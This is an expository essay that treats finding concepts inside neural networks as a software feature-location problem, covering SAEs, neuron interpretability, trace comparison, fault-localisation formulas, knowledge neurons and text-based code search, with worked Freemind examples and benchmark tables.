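The first problem is that an SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the model's activations, and a concept represented only in the missing part has no latent to find. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

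Even a concept that the dictionary covers may not correspond to a single latent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* lists splitting and absorption as known faults of these dictionaries. Splitting divides one concept among several narrower latents. Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent has taken over, so a latent for European capitals might not activate on Paris. In software terms, both faults lower recall.

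The dictionary also changes from one training run to the next. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. They trained pairs on one layer of the model Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point, and counted the entries of one transcoder that had a close match in the other. With about 32,000 entries, 9,800 (about 31%) had a match, and with a million, 22,000 (about 2%) did. A finding that a concept is in latent 4,017 is therefore a finding about one dictionary, and training a second would show whether the latent recurs.

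Some of the tests on which SAEs did well are also too easy. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, then used it to judge which highlighted words really activated that latent. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

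A random network has learned nothing, so these scores can't show that a latent reflects something the model learned. But in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they mostly responded to one word or a few. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. Whatever the unit, it's worth repeating a search on a randomised copy of the model, a control that software feature location has never needed because random code wouldn't compile.

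Another reason to hesitate over using SAEs to find a named concept is that someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a supervised method on them instead. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in which SAEs did no better than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier. In the MIB benchmark, the supervised method DAS beat SAE latents at locating a named concept. These results fit the view that SAEs are better for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for (aspect mining, in software terms) than for locating known ones (feature location).

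### The argument for neurons

About 7,600 of the 9,800 stable entries in Shabalin and Piotrowski's smallest transcoder closely matched a single neuron of the original model. If much of what a dictionary reliably finds is neurons, a search might as well start with the neurons, which need no extra training and are the same for everyone who has the model.

Neurons used to look like poor units partly because researchers often compared SAE latents with the wrong baseline. *Language Model Circuits* explains that earlier work used the dimensions of an MLP block's output vector instead of its neurons. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage concepts to line up with neurons during training. It has no such effect on the output dimensions, which are only the coordinates of a sum. On a grammar task that involves choosing between "is" and "are", switching from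 output dimensions to neurons made circuits in Llama-3.1 8B about a hundred times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and neurons did as well as SAE latents.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped write some of the early papers on polysemantic neurons, makes a much broader claim. Neurons in most current models multiply two readings of the residual stream, so their activations can be strongly positive or negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and some 2–4% are not yet understood.

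Cammarata's argument starts from InceptionV1, an older image model that supplied the best-known cases of polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. This shouldn't have helped if the neurons had mixed concepts because the model lacked room. When he made the networks smaller, their neurons came to cover broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't start mixing unrelated ones.

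He attributes most of the remaining mixing to neurons extending from one concept to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count, as Cammarata says. Counting weaker activations brings in more related concepts. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the same effect. Neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder entries at their strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when the test drew on the whole range of activations.

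The figure also concerns tangling, but a searcher has to consider scattering too. Even if each neuron has one main function, the concept of interest can be spread over fifty neurons with different functions.

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research, welcomed the essay in a short online reply but doubted its larger claims. He thinks language models perform more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, which would be impossible if each neuron did only one job. He also argues that superposition works well only with many neurons, so its absence in some of the essay's experiments, which shrink a layer to ten neurons, is weak evidence against it. He worries that looking at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly may lead to a plausible but incomplete explanation of what it does.

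Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) addressed that last worry in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. They studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons of the experts (the MLP blocks the model selects for a token) and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%, so on average the weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret, contribute little to its predictions.

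That helps a searcher, who can rank neurons by strong activations and ignore most of the rest. But the loss is an average over a lot of text, so the model could lose a rare fact completely with little effect on it. Anyone searching for such a fact should repeat the test on sentences that depend on it.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested what the descriptions could predict. Given a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description as loose as "places in the United States" would probably separate passages about Colorado from random text, but someone looking for the Colorado neuron has to distinguish it from one for Utah. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to simulate activations token by token, and the simulated values undid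 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating a neuron.

### What a neuron adds

Most neuron labels describe the texts that activate the neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead studied neurons' outputs using the J-lens, which reads out the words that a vector promotes. A neuron adds a multiple of the same vector, $w_{out}$, whenever it is active, so its output can be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it.

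One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output serves a single function. An automatic description of when the neuron activates didn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This removes one common objection to neurons, but a neuron that adds unrelated concepts at different times can still be a poor location for either one. For example, ablating the John neuron could damage the model's answers about both the tool and the Gospel.

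They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. A searcher can therefore use one test, rather than one per layer, to look for neurons that promote "Paris" throughout most of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with SAE latents.

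### How many neurons a model needs

The figure of 320 out of 4,096 comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models (models that use all their neurons on every token).

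| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The figure of 286,000 is more than fifty times the number of methods in Freemind, but it covers everything the model does to predict one token, and a single concept may need only a small part of that. The study therefore shows that the list of candidates gets longer as models grow, but not how many neurons any one concept uses.

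The result for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left unchanged a shared expert that is active on every token. If its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, according to inneratom-ai's calculation.

The experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed very selective on the tokens the model sent to their expert, but they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method. Much of the selectivity in those two models seems to come from sorting the text beforehand, though inneratom-ai hadn't yet checked this in Goodfire's model. A searcher can guard against overstating a neuron's selectivity by recording which expert it belongs to and which tokens reach that expert.

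The choice of texts may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for gibberish, for prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, and for patterns a model must learn from the prompt itself. Neuron descriptions written from ordinary text may not apply when the search is for unusual behaviour.

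Some neurons do look like useful reference points in models of any size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?*, looked for neurons that activate similarly in independently trained models. Larger models had more of these neurons, and they were more selective, but they made up a smaller share of the total. A concept represented by one of these neurons should be comparatively easy to find, but a concept represented by other neurons may not be.

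### Matching the unit to the concept

Neurons do worst on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and picked the neuron and the transcoder entry that best detected each one. The neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the text that activated each unit most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder entries and almost none of the neurons. The neurons distinguished the test examples well without responding specifically to the phrases. Someone searching for a single fixed phrase should probably try a dictionary as well, and should read a unit's strongest examples before trusting its score.

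Broader concepts can fall between the two. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons are active in one layer. The transcoder's entries for red are cleaner, and each combines two to four neurons, so a small group of neurons may be the right unit for this concept. For arithmetic, by contrast, Shabalin and Piotrowski cite work that traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in a single layer.

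Searching neurons is also becoming more like searching code. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations contributed by its community. The explanations serve as names, like those in code, but people added them after training and they may be wrong.

Attention has no neurons, so a search for a concept that depends on moving information between positions needs another unit. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects that no single tool will cover a whole model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLP blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable. He suggests using groups of several dimensions for the residual stream and favours parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into parts, for attention.

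## Comparing runs that use the concept with runs that do not

A programmer who wants to find the spell checker in a word processor can run the program once with a spell check and once without, then look at the code that ran only the first time. *Software reconnaissance* (Wilde and Scully, 1995) turned this idea into a method. The method doesn't rely on names or comments, which weights don't have.

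### Software reconnaissance

The programmer first adds code that records which units run, so that every test produces a trace. This recording can make the program much slower. Dit and colleagues describe a trial on the Apache web server in which most recording tools made the program between 7% and more than 2,000% slower, although one that recorded at fewer points made it only 1% slower.

We can sort the units into four overlapping sets by comparing traces from tests that use the function with traces from tests that don't. The last column shows how the definitions apply to one automatic save and one manual save in Freemind, when recording starts after a map is open.

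| Set | Which units belong to it | Methods, for autosave |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Every test ran them | 3, 5, 6 |
| Potentially involved | At least one test of the function ran them | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| Indispensably involved | All tests of the function ran them | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| Uniquely involved | At least one test of the function ran them, and no test of another function did | 1 |

Rubin and Chechik give the common and uniquely involved sets for this example. The potentially and indispensably involved sets are the same here because there is only one autosave test. If a second test autosaved to a full disk, a method that ran only in that test would be potentially but not indispensably involved.

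The uniquely involved set is a good place for a programmer to start, but it leaves out three of the four methods in the gold set. Method 3 is missing because manual saving also runs it. Methods 2 and 4 run when Freemind opens a map, so they appear in both traces if the recording covers that step and in neither if the recording starts later.

*Dynamic Analysis of Test and Evaluation Software* (Wilde, 2001) reports a trial on CONVERT3, a 2,335-line Fortran program that prepares geometric models of objects such as aircraft for the US Air Force. One of its functions generates the mirror image of a component. Two people who didn't know the program made a very simple model and ran the program on it once with mirroring on and once with it off. The tool marked five areas of code, all between lines 400 and 500. For another function, which sorts points, it marked the sorting subroutine and the five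 lines around the call to it.

Finding the mirroring code was much easier than understanding it. CONVERT3 runs the same section of code twice, once for the original component and once for its mirror image, and some of the marked lines had run on the first pass and others on the second. The two searchers worked this out from the order of events in the raw trace. They never fully understood what controlled the loop, because the trace didn't include the values of variables. A trace of a neural network has the opposite limitation, since it consists entirely of values and the layers run in the same order every time.

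### Poor tests and functions that are always on

Wilde recommends very simple tests, with input data as similar as possible in the two runs. The matched control about Italy serves the same purpose in a search for where a network stores the capital of France.

A badly chosen test can ruin the result. For example, if the manual-save test in Freemind takes longer than the autosave interval, the timer goes off during the test, so method 1 appears in both traces and the uniquely involved set is empty. Dit and colleagues add that the technique can't guarantee finding all of a function's code, since the tests may not run all of it.

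Even good tests can't help locate a function that runs in all of them. CONVERT3, for example, writes output records in every test, so no pair of tests can isolate the code that writes them. When Wilde and his team later ran tests for the program's whole list of functions, 56 of its 418 pieces of code (13.4%) ran every time. Another 36.6% never ran, so the traces couldn't show what that code was for.

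Language models have concepts like this too. English grammar matters in almost every English sentence, so the controls would have to be something other than ordinary sentences, such as the same words in scrambled order. But scrambling also destroys most of the meaning, so the comparison would find units for meaning as well as grammar.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare parts of a single run. Edwards and others designed a technique for distributed systems in which the developer marks the first and last events that belong to the function. Each unit's score is the share of its executions that happen between those events. A neuron's analogous score would be the share of its total activation that falls on the tokens about France.

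### Ranking units by how often they run

A single slow test can remove method 1 from the answer because each method is either in a set or out of it. Eisenberg (2004) argues in *Dynamic feature tracing* that with yes-or-no judgements like these, a programmer must characterise the function precisely or get inaccurate results. Eisenberg and De Volder (2005) likewise suspected in *Dynamic feature traces* that such judgements make a search too sensitive to the quality of its tests.

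Their technique ranks methods by the average of three scores. Multiplicity compares the percentage of the function's tests that run a method with the percentage of other tests that run it. Specialisation is higher when fewer groups of tests run the method, since a method that most groups run is probably a general utility. Depth measures how directly the tests reach the method, on the assumption that a function's tests call its code with few steps in between.

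In Freemind, suppose method 1 runs in all ten autosave tests and, because one test is slow, in one of ten manual-save tests. Method 1 is no longer unique to autosave, but it still has high multiplicity because it runs in 100% of the autosave tests and only 10% of the manual-save tests. Depth helps locate method 3, which software reconnaissance missed. Method 3 is one call below method 1 in an automatic save and two calls below method 8 in a manual save, so the autosave tests reach it slightly more directly.

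The technique works with existing tests and records which method called which, so programmers can see why a method is on the list. Dit and colleagues report that it found relevant code more effectively than software reconnaissance in a preliminary evaluation on three Java programs. Other techniques combine such counts with a text search or arrange the traces in a lattice.

Multiplicity and specialisation have straightforward counterparts in a network. For multiplicity, a searcher can compare how often a neuron is active on sentences about the capital of France and on control sentences. For specialisation, the searcher can count how many other concepts activate the neuron. Depth has no useful counterpart, because a neuron is in the same layer for every input.

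### Fault localisation, applied to neurons

Software engineers use similar counts to find bugs, comparing tests that fail with tests that pass. Let $F$ be the number of failing tests and $P$ the number of passing tests, and suppose a unit runs in $f$ of the failing tests and $p$ of the passing ones. Two standard formulas for how suspicious the unit is are

$$\text{Tarantula}=\frac{f/F}{f/F+p/P}\qquad\qquad \text{Ochiai}=\frac{f}{\sqrt{F\,(f+p)}}$$

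Jones and Harrold compared Tarantula with four other techniques in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*. A unit's Tarantula score depends only on the rates at which failing and passing tests run it. A unit gets a high Ochiai score only if it also runs in many of the failing tests.

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied these formulas, and a third called D*, to the neurons of image classifiers. A misclassified image counted as a failing test and a correctly classified one as a passing test. A neuron counted as having run if its activation was above a fixed threshold. For each class of image, the study ranked the hidden neurons and selected a group of the most suspicious ones, because a network's output usually depends on many neurons together.

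The six networks were small. Three classified handwritten digits and had 150 or 160 hidden neurons each. The other three classified colour photographs of ten kinds of object and had 512 neurons in their fully connected hidden layers.

Nobody knew which neurons were faulty, so Eniser and colleagues needed an indirect test. They took images that a network classified correctly and changed them by at most 10% of the range of pixel values to raise the activations of the suspicious neurons. If those neurons cause errors, the network should make more mistakes on these images than on images changed to raise the activations of randomly chosen neurons.

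With ten neurons identified as suspicious by Tarantula, the first digit network correctly classified only 23% of the altered images. The figure was 20% with Ochiai and 75% with ten random neurons. For the first photograph network, the figures were 20%, 16% and 79%. Both formulas did significantly better than random choice across all six networks, though the difference was sometimes small. In the third photograph network, accuracy was 88% with Ochiai's ten neurons and 91% with random ones. D* worked on the digit networks but not on the photograph networks.

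These results show that the neurons strongly influence the network's answers. Eniser and colleagues also conclude that the neurons' weights are insufficiently trained, but this doesn't follow as easily, because a well-trained neuron could also cause mistakes if an altered image pushed its activation to an unusual value.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) criticises DeepFault for its arbitrary activation threshold and for treating neurons separately. Its method first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each neuron contributed to a decision. This technique passes the score of the network's answer backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it. If one supplied 3 and another supplied 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the share.

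In each layer, the method keeps the smallest group of neurons whose contributions add up to more than 70% of the answer's score. It then applies the suspiciousness formulas to those neurons and links the most suspicious ones in successive layers into a path. It still needs an activation threshold, which Hashemifar and his co-authors set at zero.

They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, based on how often the network misclassified the altered images. But they also changed how they altered the images, raising the activations of the neurons on a path one layer at a time while keeping the earlier ones active. When they chose neurons by path but altered the images in the ordinary way, the rate was only 60.61%. So at least part of the improvement seems to come from the new way of altering images, not from a better choice of neurons.

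### Using the formulas to find a concept

Both papers look for faults, not concepts. But the formulas work for any two groups of runs, so a searcher can replace the failing tests with inputs that express a concept and the passing tests with controls. As an illustration, take 50 sentences about the capital of France, 50 controls and three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Active on concept inputs | Active on controls | Tarantula | Ochiai |
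|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| C | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Tarantula ranks B first and C last, while Ochiai ranks C above B. When the two groups are the same size, Tarantula equals the share of a neuron's activations that fall on concept inputs, which is a kind of precision. Ochiai combines this with the share of concept inputs that activate the neuron, which is a kind of recall:

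$$\text{Ochiai}=\sqrt{\frac{f}{f+p}\times\frac{f}{F}}$$

B has perfect precision and very low recall. C has perfect recall, but only half of its activations occur on concept inputs, as expected of a neuron unrelated to the concept.

B's perfect Tarantula score is weak evidence because it rests on only five sentences. A neuron that is active on five of the 100 inputs at random has a 2.8% chance of being active only on concept inputs. If all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small behaved like this, about 1,000 would score 1.00 by chance. A neuron that is active on a random half of the inputs would almost never match A's split of 40 concept inputs and 10 others. B could still be useful if its five sentences share a wording, which the searcher can check by writing more sentences like them.

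Ochiai scores always-active neurons too highly. C's activity does not distinguish concept inputs from controls, yet its score of 0.71 is the same as that of a neuron active on 25 concept inputs and no controls. Adding controls reduces the problem. With 500 controls, C's Ochiai score falls to 0.30, while its Tarantula score stays at 0.50. If A is active on the same percentage of controls as before, its Ochiai score also falls, to 0.48. Ochiai scores from searches with different proportions of controls are therefore not comparable. A searcher could rank neurons by Ochiai and discard any with a Tarantula score near 0.50.

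### When every unit runs

Every weight of a dense network takes part in every run, so a neuron has to count as "executed" only when its activation is above some threshold, and the choice of threshold can change its scores. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually about 2 on sentences about the concept and about 0.5 on controls. With a threshold of 0, it is active on all 100 inputs, like neuron C. With a threshold of 1, it might be active on 45 concept inputs and two controls, for a Tarantula score of 0.96 and an Ochiai score of 0.93. If a model's neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, the searcher also needs to count each sign separately.

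In a transformer, a neuron has a separate activation at each token, so the searcher must also choose which activation to compare. For example, a neuron could be active at "France" and inactive at "is". The searcher can use the activation at the last token or the highest activation in the sentence. If they use the highest, the controls should be about as long as the concept inputs, because a longer sentence gives a neuron more chances to reach a high value.

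Thresholds also make the uniquely involved set too strict for networks. Suppose a neuron that represents the concept has a 5% chance of being active on any given control. The chance that it stays inactive on all 50 controls is about 8%, and every extra control reduces that chance. Under the ranked scores, a few stray activations lower the neuron's score only slightly.

### Expert routing as a trace

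Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. In each expert layer, a router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring experts run. The list of chosen experts therefore shows which expert weights took part, without a threshold on activations. But the attention heads still run on every token, and so does the shared expert in the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, much like the common code in CONVERT3.

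An expert is a large unit, closer to a file than to a method, and experts don't necessarily correspond to subjects. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues examined the routing in a model that chooses two of eight experts in each layer. The choices were very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts, and only slightly different for mathematics problems. The form of the text seemed to matter more, and indentation in computer code, for example, tended to go to the same experts. In the two models that inneratom-ai tested, clustering made neurons look almost as selective as routing did, so a searcher may not need the router to group related tokens.

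The routing record is more useful for ruling units out. If an expert receives no tokens from any of the concept sentences, its neurons can't have contributed to the model's answers on those sentences. The searcher can drop those neurons before ranking the rest, whereas in a dense network no neurons can be ruled out this definitely.

### Skill neurons

Interpretability researchers have made similar comparisons without using the software terms. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for neurons that predict the right label in a task, such as whether a film review is positive. They used each neuron's average activation as its threshold, so they didn't have to choose one threshold for the whole network. They then scored each neuron by the accuracy of a rule that guesses "positive" when the neuron's activation is above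 its threshold and "negative" when it is below, or the reverse if that works better.

With the counts in the illustration, this kind of rule would be right 80% of the time for neuron A, 55% for B and 50% for C. It therefore gives low scores to both the rarely active neuron and the always active one.

Because the rule can be reversed, a neuron active on 10 concept inputs and 40 controls would also score 80%. Similarly, methods 7 and 8 in Freemind run in a manual save but not in an automatic one, and nobody would call them autosave code. A neuron that becomes less active when the concept is present is harder to rule out than these methods, because later layers can also use low activation as a signal.

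Disturbing the highest-ranked neurons damaged the model's performance on the task more than disturbing random neurons did, which is causal evidence that the counts alone can't provide. Similar tasks also shared more of their top neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues searched for single facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). Their main model was BERT, which fills in missing words. They scored each neuron by its effect on the answer, a form of attribution, instead of by how active it was. For a neuron with activation $a$, the score is

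$$a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

where $P$ is the probability of the right answer as a function of that neuron's activation, and $P'$ is its slope. The integral adds up the small changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. If nothing else in the layer changes, the total is simply $P(a)-P(0)$, the difference that the neuron makes.

Dai and colleagues calculated the scores for several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them, which left about four neurons per fact. This is a looser version of the indispensably involved set, although they don't describe it that way. Setting those neurons' activations to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

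Niu, Liu and colleagues challenged this work in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), using BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. They found that the same attribution method also picks out neurons for grammatical patterns. Changing the selected neurons usually changed the answers' probabilities but not which answer was most probable. They argue that MLP weights may store complex patterns, but that these patterns are not knowledge.

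The result about grammar is a bigger problem for the name "knowledge neuron" than for the search. A method that measures effects on the output should be able to find neurons for grammar if the prompts depend on grammar. But the result does point to a weakness in the search, which selects neurons using different wordings of a fact and no matched controls. A neuron that promotes the names of all capital cities could score highly on every wording of the question about France. It would be indispensably involved but not uniquely involved, and also scoring it on the question about Italy would reveal this.

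The small effect on answers is harder to dismiss. If the probability of "Paris" falls by 29%, from 0.60 to 0.43, "Paris" may still be the most likely word. The four neurons would then be at most part of where the network stores the concept.

Using several wordings can also cause a search to miss relevant neurons. In *Knowledge Localization* (2024), Chen, Cao and colleagues found that different wordings of the same fact can involve different neurons. Keeping only the neurons that most wordings share then removes some that matter for one wording, just as the indispensably involved set in Freemind would leave out code that runs only when the disk is full. To find everything that produces "Paris", a searcher should compare each wording with its own control and then combine the results.

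## Ranking units by their text

Methods 2 and 4 in Freemind set up the autosave job when a map opens, so a trace that starts later misses both. But method 2 has "automatic save" in its name and method 4 has it in a comment, so a programmer could find them without running the program. Text-based feature location ranks every method in a program by how well its words match a query. Weights contain no words, so anyone searching a network this way has to produce text first.

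### Turning methods into vectors

Dit, Revelle and Poshyvanyk describe the standard procedure in *Integrating Information Retrieval, Execution and Link Analysis Algorithms to Improve Feature Location*. The searcher decides what counts as a document, usually the full text of one method. A program then removes operators and the programming language's keywords, splits compound names (`featureLocation` becomes "feature" and "location") and reduces words to their stems, so that "stemmed" matches "stem". It then builds a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each method, where each entry is the number of times that word occurs in that method. The query is cleaned the same way and becomes one more column.

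The usual measure of how well a method's column $d$ matches the query $q$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(d,q)=\frac{d\cdot q}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}$$

With plain word counts, the cosine is 0 when the two texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. As an example, Rubin and Chechik compare the query "automatic save file" with the names of the eight Freemind methods. The full name of method 2, `MindMapMapModel.doAutomaticSave.doAutomaticSave`, contains "automatic", "do", "save" and "map" twice each, and "mind" and "model" once each. Its cosine with the query is $4/(\sqrt{18}\sqrt{3})\approx 0.54$.

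Plain counts treat all words alike, although "save" occurs in six of the eight names and so does little to distinguish them. Term frequency–inverse document frequency (tf-idf) corrects for this by multiplying each count by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of methods and $n$ is the number that contain the word. With base-10 logarithms, "save" gets a weight of 0.12 and "automatic", which occurs in two names, gets 0.60. Adding the weighted counts of the query words gives method 2 a score of $2\times0.60+2\times0.12=1.44$. "File" adds nothing because no name contains it.

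Latent semantic indexing (LSI) instead looks for words that tend to occur together. It factorises the matrix with singular value decomposition and keeps only the $k$ strongest patterns:

$$A\approx U_k\,\Sigma_k\,V_k^{\top}$$

Each method and the query then become short vectors of $k$ numbers, which the searcher compares by cosine. Words that often appear in the same method end up close together, so a method can match a query without containing any of its words. Dit, Revelle and Poshyvanyk keep 300 patterns for real programs, while the Freemind example uses three.

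| No. | Part of autosave? | tf-idf score | LSI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.12 | −0.20 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | −0.55 |
| 5 | No | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 6 | No | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 7 | No | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| 8 | No | 0 | −0.69 |

Searchers commonly treat a positive LSI score as a match. That returns methods 1, 2, 5 and 6, so precision and recall are both one half. The ranking is better than it looks from those two figures, with an average precision of about 0.77. Its first two methods are correct, so a programmer who only wants somewhere to start reading can start at the top of the list.

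The two misses have different causes. Method 3 contains "save", as methods 5 and 6 do, but it probably scores lower because its class, `MindMapMapModel`, adds "map" to its name twice and the query doesn't mention maps. Method 4 scores badly because this small example uses only the names. The part of its code that Rubin and Chechik print contains "automatic" eight times, along with "save" and "files", so a search over whole methods would probably rank it near the top.

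### When the words don't match

Programmers often use different words for the same concept and the same words for different concepts. *ConcernBERT* (Lefever, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. Two access-control methods, one that compares a user's role with "admin" and one that looks through a list of permissions, share almost no vocabulary. The methods `logEnd` and `payEnd` look nearly identical, but the first records an event and the second completes a payment. LSI can link the two access-control methods only if the program uses their vocabularies together somewhere else.

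Lefever and colleagues trained a neural model on about two million Java files to place methods from the same class close together, whatever words they contain. They then mixed the methods of two classes and tested whether a model could separate them again. Their model scored 31% higher than the runner-up, LSI. LSI, a matrix factorisation from 1990, still beat several much newer neural models, though sorting methods into classes is not the same as finding a feature.

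### Averaging text and traces

Text and traces go wrong in different places, so it makes sense to combine them. Poshyvanyk, Guéhéneuc and colleagues (2007), in *Feature Location using Probabilistic Ranking of Methods based on Execution Scenarios*, call their combination PROMESIR. It treats a text search and a trace comparison as two experts that each score every method, and takes a weighted average:

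$$s=\lambda\,s_{text}+(1-\lambda)\,s_{trace}$$

In case studies on the Mozilla web browser and the Eclipse development environment, the combination located features significantly better than either expert alone. On Freemind, it would rank methods 5 and 6 lower, since they match the query but also run in every manual save.

A technique called SITIR instead uses the trace as a filter and ranks only the methods that ran. This shortens the list, but it drops any method missing from the trace, however well its text matches. If the trace started after the map was open, SITIR would drop methods 2 and 4, whereas averaging would only rank them lower.

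The filter is useless for a dense network because every neuron runs on every token, but averaging is easy to apply. A searcher could rank each neuron by how selectively it responds to sentences about the capital of France, rank it again by how well its text matches "capital of France", and average the two ranks.

### How language models search code

Coding agents built on language models mostly search as a programmer would, by listing files, looking for strings and reading the results. *Extracting Conceptual Knowledge to Locate Software Issues* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how this fails in a large program. One example concerns the warning that appears when the last member leaves a group chat in Expensify, an expense-management app with about two million lines of code. Searching for "leave", "member" and "group" returns 19, 137 and 139 functions respectively.

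The code that triggers the warning is one call inside a 792-line function that mostly does other things. The fix also changed a function that counts the group's members and two that deal with invitations. So the concept is both tangled with other code and scattered across several functions, and an agent working from the bug report alone settled on the wrong page of the app.

RepoLens writes extra text for the agent to search. A language model separately describes what a function does with each noun in its identifiers, such as "group", so a long function gets many short descriptions instead of one summary. When a bug report arrives, RepoLens finds the descriptions whose nouns match the report's title, groups them with related ones from across the program, and passes the ten most relevant groups to the agent as hints.

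Wang and colleagues tested this on 216 bugs, using GPT-4o to run three existing tools. The figures are the share of bugs for which the tool named at least one correct function:

| Tool | First guess | First guess with RepoLens | Top ten | Top ten with RepoLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLess | 10.2% | 23.1% | 25.0% | 44.9% |
| OpenHands | 9.7% | 14.4% | 21.8% | 35.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 16.7% | 17.1% | 31.9% | 44.4% |

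The hints clearly improve the top ten. Results for the first guess are less consistent, and mini-SWE-agent's gain there is one bug out of 216. The large percentage improvements highlighted in the paper also need careful reading. The largest, 504%, is a rise from 0.46% to 2.78%, or from one bug to six.

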